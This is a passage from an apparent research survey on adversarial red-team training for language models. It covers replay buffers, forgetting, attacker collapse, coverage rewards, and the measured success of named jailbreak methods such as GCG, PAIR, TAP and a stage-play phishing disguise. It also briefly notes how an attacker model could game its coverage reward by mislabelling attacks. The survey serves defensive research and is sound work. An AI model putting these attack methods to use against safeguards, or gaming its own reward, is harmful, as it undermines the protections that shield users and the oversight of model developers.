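A separate experiment partly answers the worry about practice. Yu and colleagues saved attackers and defenders throughout the full system's training and matched them against each other. Attackers succeeded at most 1.88% of the time against defenders from later rounds. These attackers wrote new prompts, so the defenders had retained resistance to their methods and not only to stored examples. But without the same experiment on a system that lacks a pool, we can't tell whether replay caused this.

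The results in the table come from one training run per version. Each test used 4,000 attacks, so random variation in the sampled answers can't explain a 17-point gap. Chance differences between training runs could still matter, since an attacker may abandon its early methods sooner in one run than in another. The steep decline with age appears in the only run without replay and in none of the three with it. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs are still needed to test it.

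### Why the order of additions matters

Yu and colleagues also measured how each component affected resistance to 2,000 test prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks. This test measures general robustness rather than forgetting, since the attacks don't come from the defender's own training.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8% |
| MAGIC + replay pool | 17.8% |
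| MAGIC + grid | 19.3% |
| MAGIC + grid + replay pool | 15.0% |
| MAGIC + grid + coverage reward | 16.0% |
| Full DACE | 6.8% |

Adding replay to MAGIC lowers the rate by 2.0 points, but removing it from the full system raises the rate by 9.2, because the effect of replay depends on which other components are present. The coverage reward needs the grid, so the three components can be added in only three orders. The reduction attributed to replay is 2.0 points if it is added first, 4.3 if it is added between the grid and the reward, and 9.2 if it is added last. The total improvement is 13 points in every order, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide it among the components.

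The results differ because replay and the coverage reward each work better with the other. Once the grid is in place, replay alone removes 4.3 points and the reward alone removes 3.3, while the two together remove 12.5. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that replay works well only when the pool contains many kinds of attack. Alternatively, an attacker that keeps changing its methods may cause the defender to forget more, leaving more for replay to prevent. Yu and colleagues didn't run the test with 4,000 old attacks on MAGIC, which has neither component. Doing so would show whether a narrower attacker causes less forgetting.

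The smallest of these effects may be noise. Across three training runs, WildJailbreak success rates had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for MAGIC and 0.7 for full DACE. A 2.0-point difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that replay alone helps, but a 9.2-point difference is much larger than this variation.

These figures also depend on the judge. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, supplied both the training rewards and the scores in the table. When Yu and colleagues rescored the full DACE system with two judges not used in training, WildGuard and GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 6.8% to 25.7% under both. MAGIC's rate was 46.7% under WildGuard, which widened DACE's advantage, but 26.2% under GPT-4o, which almost eliminated it. The intermediate versions have no scores from other judges, so the benefit of replay could be larger or smaller than the table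 shows.

### Where defenders forget little

Some systems show almost no forgetting. Wang, Qin and colleagues tested Lifelong Safety Alignment on six published kinds of attack that had informed its training. The attacks' average success rate fell from 15.0% against the original defender to 0.2% after one iteration and zero after two. Nearly all of the improvement came from blocking one kind of attack, which hides a request inside code and originally worked 68.5% of the time. But there were only two iterations, and each retrained the original model, so there was little opportunity for forgetting.

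Dinan and colleagues' classifiers, which also kept training on every earlier attack, forgot little too. MART is more informative because its defender became safer in every round without any stored attacks. MAGIC has no replay either, yet it cut WildJailbreak's success rate from 70.1% to 19.8%. Training without replay can therefore make a defender much safer overall, even if some individual repairs fail during training.

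Forgetting should be mild when successive attacks resemble each other, because training against the new ones also reinforces the defenses against the old ones. It should be worse when training contains no attacks, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Safety Self-Play doesn't show how much replay reduces forgetting, because Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their model only on standard attacks, not on the ones it had seen earlier in training.

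### Alternatives to replay

Retraining the original model on every stored attack, as Lifelong Safety Alignment does, takes more computation with each round. If each of ten rounds finds the same number of attacks, training only on new ones processes ten rounds' worth of data, while retraining from the start each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds' worth. *In-Cell Learning* suggests that rehearsing earlier material can greatly improve retention. After all six sets of sentences, its model recalled 12.6% of the facts without rehearsal and 31.0% with it, though the latter was still only about half the level possible when the model learned everything together.

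A less resource-intensive option is to penalize the defender for moving away from an earlier version of itself. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by resisting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, so it preserves refusals only indirectly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tested EWC on models that went through a series of ordinary fine-tuning tasks and reported an attack success rate of 17.4%. On Llama 3.1, however, EWC made safety worse, with a rate of 40.2%.

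Marek and colleagues instead penalize changes in what the model would write. Their training loss is

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL divergence on old data.

The KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test on a small Llama chat model learning Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge. Ordinary training on the same kind of old data, taken from another model's pretraining set, made forgetting worse, possibly because the model had to learn unfamiliar text as well. Similarly, a safety loop might work better if it preserved the defender's own successful refusals instead of training the defender on another model's refusals.

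The choice of reference model is crucial. Suppose the original defender refuses the stage-play prompt 25% of the time and the repaired one refuses it 95% of the time. Treating each answer as simply a refusal or not, the penalties are:

| Current chance of refusal | Penalty with repaired defender as reference | Penalty with original defender as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
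| 25% | 1.13 | 0 |

GRPO often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, its starting point. This helps preserve general ability, but it protects only the refusals that the model had before adversarial training began. When a later repair fades, the defender moves back towards the original model, so the penalty shrinks and encourages the relapse. This effect is slight in DACE, which uses a very small penalty coefficient of 0.001. If the repaired defender were the reference instead, the penalty would grow as the repair faded.

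A penalty on outputs also needs suitable prompts. Marek and colleagues' models can generate their own replay text without stored data, but a chat model writing freely would seldom produce a jailbreak. Protecting a specific repair still requires a store of old attacks, so the penalty is another way to use a failure buffer. The penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes, including any refusals of harmless requests.

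Marek and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more training steps, while replay allows faster training with little forgetting. They also found that replay can't prevent forgetting when a model has almost no spare capacity. A tiny model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which nearly filled its capacity, could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. The same model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without this loss. Learning to refuse a request in another disguise probably takes far less capacity than learning a language, but small models trained on very large amounts of text may have less capacity left for new repairs.

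Developers can also choose new training data that does less damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* leaves out the examples that would cause the largest updates. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 was 5.6 times lower with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning. This is a reasonable way to protect refusals while teaching a model something harmless, but in an adversarial loop, the examples that cause large updates may well be the attacks the defender most needs to learn from.

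Merging weights requires no old prompts during training. Developers average the weights of an earlier defender with those of the current one, perhaps counting the current one more heavily, and hope that the result keeps the strengths of both. But a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so an average of two defenders that each resist a different attack may resist both, one or neither. DACE, Safety Self-Play and Lifelong Safety Alignment don't use merging. Developers who tried it would still need a store of old attacks to test which ones the merged model resists.

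## Why does the search for new failures stall, and can a buffer help?

A failure buffer can only store attacks that the loop has found. In many loops the attack success rate falls as training goes on, so fewer new failures reach the buffer. The rate may fall because the defender has improved, because the attacker has become weaker, or because the attacker is repeating a trick that the defender has learned to refuse. Only the first is good news, but the training log can look the same in all three cases.

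### Testing saved models against each other

Developers can separate these explanations by saving both models after each round and pairing attackers with defenders from other rounds. In these invented results, the success rate falls from 40% to 10% whichever explanation is true:

| Pairing | Defender improved | Attacker weakened | Attacker repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacker, old defender | 40% | 40% | 40% |
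| New attacker, new defender | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| New attacker, old defender | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Old attacker, new defender | 5% | 40% | 35% |

If the defender has improved, it resists both the old attacker and the new one. If the attacker has weakened, it does badly even against the old defender. If the attacker has become repetitive, it does very well against the old defender, which hasn't learned to refuse its one type of attack. The new defender blocks that type but is still vulnerable to the old attacker's wider range of attacks.

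Forgetting could produce the same figures as repetition, because a defender that has forgotten old attacks also does badly against the old attacker. Developers therefore need to measure how varied the attacks are, as well as how often they succeed. The full test is feasible for small models. Pairing each of ten attackers with each of ten defenders on 320 harmful goals takes 32,000 answers but only 3,200 attack prompts, provided the attackers write without seeing the defender's replies.

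Yu and colleagues ran this test on DACE. Later attackers succeeded more often against any given defender, and later defenders resisted any given attacker better. But when the attacker and defender came from the same round, the success rate stayed between 1.56% and 3.44%. Someone who saw only those matched results might conclude that training had stalled, although both models were improving. The counts behind these rates are small, equivalent to 5 and 11 successes on 320 prompts.

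Defenders from outside the training loop give a cleaner measure of the attacker, because they stay fixed and have never trained against it. Yu and colleagues tested attackers from DACE and from MAGIC, the loop that DACE builds on, against four outside chat models, using 600 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attacker | Average success on four outside models | Success on its own loop's defender |
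|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 5.3% |

By step 300, each attacker rarely beats the defender it trains with. DACE's attacker is strong but faces a strong defender, whereas MAGIC's attacker has become weak. It succeeds less often against the outside models than an untrained attacker, which succeeds 33.5% of the time. MAGIC's defender is also less secure than it appears in its own training loop, where the attacker beats it only 3.8% of the time, because DACE's attacker beats it 16.3% of the time.

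It is less clear why MAGIC's attacker declined. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between MAGIC and DACE to the variety of their attacks. Over the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacks covered 46% of a grid of attack types, and DACE's covered 88%. But the two sets of attacks had almost the same entropy, equivalent to an even spread over 29 cells for MAGIC and 32 for DACE, so most of the extra cells that DACE covered must have held few attacks.

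A shortage of successful attacks may also have contributed. If each attack has a 3.8% chance of working, 86% of groups of four contain no success, so GRPO has few successes to reinforce. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar problem when neither model had any practice. The defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Training the attacker alone beforehand helped, and the final defender was safer on average.

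The results in the table come from one training run per system. In another test, against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, MAGIC's attacker outperformed the untrained attacker in nine of ten comparisons. Yu and colleagues don't say which training step the attackers in that test came from, so the test may have used a version from before the decline.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker can also collapse while its success rate is rising. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and rewarded it only for success. After every update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful goals. Tava converted the prompts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and then calculated

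attack diversity retention = average distance between the trained attacker's prompts for the same goal / the same average for the untrained attacker.

A retention of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety. In three runs, retention fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 updates, while the typical share of training attacks that beat the current defender rose from 4% to 40%. The defender was learning too slowly to block the attacks the attacker used most, so the success rate did not reveal that the attacks were becoming alike.

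*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looks for the cause by comparing three versions of the loop over 24 iterations, with one run of each.

| Version | Retention at iteration 12 | Retention at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

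The attacks lost variety sooner when the defender was frozen than when it was trained, though by iteration 24 both versions had lost about the same amount. Training the defender is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of collapse. It seems to delay collapse, perhaps by blocking a common attack before it replaces the others.

The length of that delay is uncertain. The loops with a trained and a frozen defender had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. Tava's three earlier runs, all with a trained defender, scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so 0.891 was unusually high. Each defender update lasted only about 12 optimizer steps, and heavier training might have had a different effect.

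The leading explanation for the stall is that the reward is as high for repeating an old trick as for finding a new one. GRPO can also amplify the effect of attacks that happen to succeed early. If one of 16 attacks on a goal succeeds, that attack gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. In the three earlier runs, groups with a single success accounted for between 45% and 66% of all positive advantage during the first three updates.

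A small difference in success rate can compound. Suppose one style of attack works 60% of the time and the rest work 50% of the time, and the attacker uses each style in proportion to its successes in the previous round. The odds of using the more successful style grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so its share rises from 10% to about 50% after 12 rounds and 90% after 24. Tava's records are consistent with this pattern. Late in the run with a trained defender, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks. Over the last four iterations, between 83% and 88% of all training attacks began with the same four words.

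But Tava never changed the reward, so these records can't prove that the reward caused the collapse. Some of the measured loss comes from attacks growing longer. Comparing only attacks of similar length raises the final retention with a trained defender from 0.55 to 0.68, but the loss is still substantial.

### More successes, but less harmful ones

A loop's success rate can also rise while its attacks become less useful. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker no examples of jailbreaks and used GRPO to let it discover disguises for harmful requests. The reward multiplies two scores, one for getting past the defender and eliciting a specific, convincing answer, and one for whether that answer still serves the original harmful goal. The attacker therefore gets little reward for turning a harmful request into a harmless one.

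They ran three cycles of attack and defence, and measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more convincing and specific they are. They also tried five published attack methods kept out of training.

| Cycle | Average harm score, five outside attacks | Share of CHASE's own attacks not refused | Harm score, CHASE's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
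| Before training | 0.479 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 0.22 |

The defender refused a smaller share of CHASE's own attacks with each cycle, but its answers became much less harmful. Dividing the harm score by the share of attacks not refused gives an average harm of about 0.92 per successful attack in the first cycle and 0.29 in the third. A buffer that stored every prompt the defender didn't refuse would therefore grow faster in the third cycle, but mostly with prompts that drew less harmful answers.

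The falling scores on outside attacks suggest that the defender improved, since those methods didn't depend on CHASE's attacker. Each cycle removed less harm than the one before, partly because less remained, but the reductions also shrank as a share of the remaining score, from 43% to 40% to 29%. Markasserithodi and colleagues didn't pair saved attackers with saved defenders, so the drop in the quality of CHASE's own attacks could reflect a stronger defender, a weaker attacker or both.

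The CHASE experiments also included a defender trained the same way, but only on prompts from PAIR, a method in which a model rewrites a jailbreak after reading the target's refusals. On one benchmark, this defender cut PAIR's harm score by 87% but did not reduce the score of PAP, a method based on persuasion. Its average reduction over all five attacks was 29%, compared with 43% for the defender trained on CHASE's attacks. Replaying the output of a collapsed attacker could produce a defender with similarly uneven protection.

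### Rewarding attacks of a new kind

Making an attacker's word choices more random doesn't necessarily make its strategies more varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods of preserving randomness in the attacker's token choices. One improved variety slightly and was hard to tune. The other kept the token choices random, but the attacker still relied on the same main strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

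DACE does this with its 120-cell grid of harms and styles, such as slang or role play. The attacker declares a cell for each attack. The loop then calculates how much the attack would raise the entropy of the archive of past successes, and compares this with the best possible choice:

coverage reward = increase in entropy from this attack / largest increase that any one attack could give.

A negative result counts as zero. The attacker receives the full amount if the attack succeeds and half if it fails, on top of its usual reward for success. Take a grid of only four cells and an archive of ten attacks:

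| Cell | Attacks in archive | Change in entropy | Reward if attack succeeds | Reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | +0.019 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 | +0.097 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| D | 0 | +0.223 | 1 | 0.50 |

Another attack in crowded cell A earns no coverage reward, however the attacker rewords it. The division keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows. With 100 attacks in the same proportions, an attack in cell D would raise entropy by only 0.047, but its reward would still be 1.

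Without this reward, Yu and colleagues found successful attacks in about 35% of cells, and that share barely changed between steps 100 and 300. With it, the share reached 89% by step 100 and 100% by step 200. The final archive was as varied as one spread evenly over 75 cells, compared with 12 without the reward. They ran each version only once, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. The result also strengthens the case against success-only rewards, although DACE used different models and a different measure of variety from Tava's experiments.

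Because the attacker chooses its own label, it could earn the coverage reward by labelling a familiar attack with a rare cell. Yu and colleagues checked 4,000 attacks at each of three training steps with a separate classifier. Its labels matched the attacker's on both harm and style at least 94% of the time, and the mislabelled attacks earned no more coverage reward than the others. A more basic limit is that people chose the grid in advance, so the attacker gets no coverage reward for writing a kind of attack that fits no cell.

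In these results, the buffer also helped the search, mostly by recording what the attacker had already tried. When Yu and colleagues stopped replaying old attacks to the defender but kept the coverage reward, coverage still reached 99% by step 300. It was lower at step 100, at 75% compared with 89% with replay, so replay may have pushed the attacker into new cells sooner by keeping old ones defended.

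### When training goes in circles

Two models can also keep changing without making lasting progress. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player always switches to the move that beats the opponent's latest one, the players cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever getting better at the game.

A safety loop could cycle in a similar way if the attacker returned to the stage-play disguise once the defender had forgotten it. Cross-testing would reveal this, because the newest attacker would beat the newest defender but lose to an older defender that still had the stage-play repair. DACE's tests showed no sign of such a cycle. But in its version without replay, early attacks worked about three times as often at the end, so an attacker could have gained by returning to them.

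The rules of rock-paper-scissors create a cycle because no move beats all the others. In safety training, by contrast, a defender can learn to refuse harmful requests however they are disguised. Wen and colleagues prove that if every prompt has a safe fallback answer, such as a refusal, a defender at their game's equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium, since MAGIC's defender practises only on what the current attacker writes. But it does suggest that a cycle would come from forgetting or limited practice, which replay can address, rather than from the game itself.

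Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is a standard remedy for such cycles in game theory. Each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. Suppose an opponent has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, ending with scissors. A player who looks only at the last move picks rock, which would have won two of those rounds and lost three. A player using fictitious play picks paper, which would have won five and lost two. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average choices approach an equilibrium.

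Machine learning researchers use the same idea when they keep a hall of fame of past opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league that included frozen copies of earlier agents. Its main agents played more often against the opponents that still beat them, which is prioritized replay applied to whole opponents. The league also included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents.

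### Storing attacks, attackers or defenders

Replaying a stored attack, which is a fixed piece of text, checks whether a particular repair has held. A stored attacker is a model that can write new prompts for new goals, so running it again checks whether the defender can resist its methods, including wordings that nobody stored. A failure buffer is also an incomplete record of past attackers, because it leaves out their failed attacks and often deletes the ones that the defender has learned to refuse.

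Old attackers can be worth keeping. In MAGIC, the step-150 attacker was three times as successful against outside models as the step-300 attacker, so a loop that saved only the latest version would have lost the better one. Saving attackers needn't take much storage, because a loop can save small adapters, sets of extra weights added to an unchanged base model, instead of copying the whole model each time. Tava trained adapters of this kind, as did Markasserithodi and colleagues. The computing time needed to generate new attacks is a bigger constraint than storage. DACE, Safety Self-Play and Lifelong Safety Alignment all store attacks, but none trains its defender against saved earlier attackers.

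When the current defender refuses everything, a past defender may still fail often enough for the attacker to learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training against a varied pool of defenders, and OpenAI's GPT-Red already trains against a population of them. But the attacker also keeps earning rewards for old tricks that work on old defenders. The range of attacks that Tava's attacker used narrowed fastest against a defender that never changed, so a pool of past defenders could speed up this narrowing unless the attacker also earned a reward for variety.

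### How a buffer can make the stall worse

Patterns that are common in the attacker's prompts will also be common in the buffer. If 85% of the buffer's prompts share one opening, a random batch of 32 replays will contain about 27 prompts with that opening. Filtering out exact duplicates, as DACE does, won't remove reworded copies. Prioritizing replays by success rate may increase the imbalance, since Tava found that the most common opening was also more successful than the alternatives.

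Stored successes can narrow the search directly when the attacker uses them as starting points, as in MART. In Tava's experiments, attacks that most resembled a previous success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. Starting from old successes is therefore a good way to find failures quickly, but many will be variations on ones already found.

Replay also uses computing time that could go towards finding new failures. Each DACE defender step generates 128 answers to old attacks. If the defender already refuses most of these attacks, many of the GRPO groups produce no training signal. Those 128 answers could instead test 128 new attacks once each, and if 5% of those worked, the loop would find about six new failures. DACE avoided this trade-off by generating extra answers, but a team with a fixed budget would have to cut something else.

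Choosing the kind of attack before the prompt would reduce the crowding. If the buffer held ten kinds and the loop drew from each equally often, the dominant opening would fill about three of the 32 places in a batch instead of 27. This works best for attacks that the defender has mostly learned to refuse. If one attack dominates the buffer because it still works, limiting its share would slow the training that the defender needs most.

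## Does the model learn a general defence or only the stored attacks?

A defender that resists every attack in its failure buffer may have learned to recognise harmful requests even when they are disguised, or it may only recognise the prompts it trained on. Published experiments mostly suggest something in between. Resistance carries over well to new prompts of the kind used in training, but less predictably to other kinds. Measured resistance also tends to be lower when the judge scoring it was not used in training.

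### Four levels of test

Tests differ in how far they go beyond the training data. The stage-play jailbreak, which gets a phishing email by calling it a prop letter, gives an example of each level:

| Test | Example | What a low success rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | The original stage-play prompt | This repair has held |
| New prompts of the same kind | A prop letter from a fake tax office | The defender can handle the disguise, not just one prompt |
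| New kinds of attack | A conversation that works up to the phishing email over several turns | Resistance extends to methods the defender never met |
| An attacker that adapts to the finished model | A program that rewrites its prompt after every refusal | This attacker can't find a weakness within its budget |

The last test overlaps with the others, because an adaptive attacker can use an old method or a new one. But a fixed set of prompts measures the defender's average failure rate, while an adaptive attacker looks for the worst case. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of working, the success rate on a fixed set is 1%, but an attacker who can try 100 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

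Defences that looked strong on fixed sets of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training can't be relied on to make models reject harmful requests.

### Overfitting without stored attacks

Replaying a fixed set of attacks is an obvious way to overfit, but image classifiers can overfit even when training generates every attack afresh. In adversarial training for images, an attack changes each picture slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, and the classifier then trains on the changed picture. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimize

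Σ max loss(f(x + δ; θ), y),

where the sum runs over training images *x* with labels *y*, and the maximum is over all small changes δ. A typical limit lets each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range. The attack nudges the pixels repeatedly in whichever direction raises the loss, and it always runs against the current weights, so no attack is ever stale.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked how often adversarially trained image classifiers misclassified attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, the error fell to 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

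The classifiers had no stored attacks to memorize, so they must have overfitted to the training images. In a safety loop, the list of harmful goals corresponds to those images. If an attacker keeps finding new ways to disguise the same few hundred goals, the defender could learn to refuse only those goals, so a test needs new goals as well as new prompts.

Stopping training early was the best way to reduce overfitting. With it, the standard method performed as well as TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Other common ways to reduce overfitting did not reliably improve on early stopping. But developers can only tell when to stop by testing on data outside the training set. The 43.2% figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test images themselves.

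### What an up-to-date target adds

The break-and-repair experiments on offensive messages stopped after three rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a different task. Crowdworkers read one of ten short passages and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't, and a model had to classify each sentence.

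One group of workers wrote sentences without a model. A second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and about 7,000 per group passed a check by other workers. Experts wrote the test set, nearly 1,000 sentences about the same passages, without trying to fool any model.

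For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences made the best training data. By round 20, a model trained on the third group's sentences made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary sentences. Its accuracy was still only 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

To check whether the data helped other models, the researchers also trained a newer one, ALBERT, on each set. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary sentences, 84.6% with those aimed at the frozen model and 85.8% with those aimed at the updated one. Updating the target therefore added 1.2 points. The groups targeting the frozen and updated models both wrote new sentences every round, so this comparison doesn't show how much new data helps compared with a fixed set.

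The gain probably arises because a trick that fools a frozen model keeps working, so workers have little need to find another. Against the updated model, they succeeded less and less often, and their sentences became more complex and varied. A failure buffer filled over many rounds should benefit in the same way, provided the attacker responds as the workers did and doesn't collapse into repeating a few attacks.

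Twenty rounds of attack and repair improved the models' understanding of the ten passages, but the improvement did not measurably extend beyond them. On two outside tests of the same skill, all three final models did about as well as the model they started from.

### R2D2 and its pool of unfinished attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set and a defence for language models called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. R2D2 trains the model against GCG, an attack that adds text to a prompt and alters it token by token until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is".

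GCG is slow. One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. R2D2 uses eight attacks in each of 500 updates, so building all 4,000 from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved each one a little whenever it came up:

1. The loop draws eight attacks from the pool at random.
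2. GCG improves each of them for five steps against the current model, and the new versions replace the old ones.
3. The model trains on the eight attacks. One part of the loss lowers the probability of the harmful opening, another raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and a third keeps up its performance on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, the loop resets a random 20% of the pool, so that GCG starts again on 36 attacks.

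The run took 128 processor-hours. On average, an attack comes up once every 22 or 23 updates, and GCG adapts it to the current model before the model trains on it. This largely avoids the problem with a buffer of finished prompts, which become outdated as the model changes. The resets are meant to keep the pool varied, but they happen whether or not an attack is working, so the loop can discard one that was about to succeed. About 13% of the original attacks (24) would survive until the last 50 updates.

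Mazeika and colleagues compared the trained model with Zephyr, a chat model built from the same base. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's test requests.

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr | R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimizes added text token by token | 69.4% | 6.3% | 91% |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts the request into known templates | 66.5% | 13.7% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | Mutates and recombines readable jailbreaks | 75.6% | 17.2% | 77% |
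| PAIR | A model rewrites the prompt after each refusal | 59.1% | 47.8% | 19% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several rewrites at once | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9% |

GCG searched again from scratch against the finished R2D2 model, so its low success rate can't come from memorized strings. R2D2 had learned to resist GCG as a method, but it gained very little resistance to PAIR and TAP.

Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to how much those attacks differ from GCG, and suggest training on several kinds of attack. Human-written jailbreaks also look nothing like GCG's strings, yet R2D2 resisted them well. Part of that gain probably reflects a greater tendency to refuse anything harmful, since the success rate of undisguised requests also fell, from 67.8% to 15.0%. Another possibility is that R2D2 mainly suppresses the compliant openings that GCG aims for. AutoDAN guides its search similarly, whereas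 PAIR and TAP respond to the whole reply.

The attack's success depended on the kind of request as well as the kind of attack. GCG failed on all of HarmBench's standard requests but succeeded on 23.5% of the requests that come with a page of background information, such as a profile of the person to be deceived.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion later reported that a version of their Simple Adaptive Attack, built around a prompt full of examples, broke R2D2 on every request they tried.

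### Training on a wider range of attacks

DACE trains on many styles of readable disguise, and its resistance seems to generalise more widely. Yu and colleagues tested the finished defender with published attacks that search for prompts that defeat it. The table below gives the attacks' success rates on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged the first four rows.

| Attack | Before training | MAGIC | DACE |
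|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 94.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

DACE cut TAP's success rate by about half, while R2D2 cut it by 9%. DACE also cut GCG's success rate by three quarters without training on optimized strings like GCG's. The two sets of experiments used different models and judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on readable disguises helps against optimized strings more than training on optimized strings helps against readable disguises.

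MAGIC, which has no replay pool, achieves most of the improvement in every row. DACE improves on MAGIC by between 1 point (against GCG) and 12 points (against AutoDAN-Turbo), but none of these tests removed the pool alone, so the further gains could come from DACE's coverage reward as easily as from its pool.

X-Teaming is the clearest test of a new kind of attack because it spreads a harmful request over a conversation, while everything in DACE's grid fits in a single message. It tries ten strategies for each of 158 goals and succeeds on a goal if any strategy works. Its 79.1% success rate against DACE means that the model resisted all ten strategies on 33 goals, compared with 8 before training and 23 for MAGIC. The gain from training is too large to be chance, but a second training run could shrink or reverse the ten-goal lead over MAGIC.

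Individual strategies succeeded 37.5% of the time against DACE, down from 50.7%. If every strategy had a 37.5% chance on every goal, at least one would succeed on about 99% of goals. The actual figure is lower because some goals are now well protected, while many strategies work on others.

### How the training objective affects transfer

When models are trained on the same attacks, the training method may affect how far the defence extends. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) compared models that had learned to refuse through supervised training with models trained on preferences between better and worse answers.

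On fixed sets of harmful requests, several of the supervised models looked almost as safe as the preference-trained ones. But after 100 steps of search, GCG's strings had raised the supervised models' rate of harmful answers by at least 40 points, while they had no effect on two preference-trained models, Llama 2 Chat and Starling. One supervised model, trained on Llama 2 Chat's answers, learned to refuse harmful requests but not to resist GCG.

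A string that broke a supervised model also tended to work on requests that GCG had not used in its search, including ones on unrelated subjects. A single missed attack can therefore work on many harmful requests, so the number of unsolved prompts in a buffer may understate the danger.

The preference-trained models also differed in other ways, and human attackers had extensively tested some of them. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues used each method to train a version of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, and GCG broke both versions equally fast. They suspect that the model or the data set was too small. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the evidence that preference training itself was responsible is fairly weak.

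A more recent method trains the model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. The defender receives the disguised request and writes an answer. The other copy, which stays frozen, receives the plain request and scores each token of the defender's answer:

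score = log(defender's probability) − log(frozen copy's probability).

Suppose the defender begins with "Title", the start of a film script. It gives that word a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy, which was about to refuse, gives it 0.01. The score is log(60), or about 4.1, and training makes the word less likely. If the defender gives "sorry" a probability of 0.3 and the frozen copy gives it 0.9, the score is about −1.1 and training makes that word more likely.

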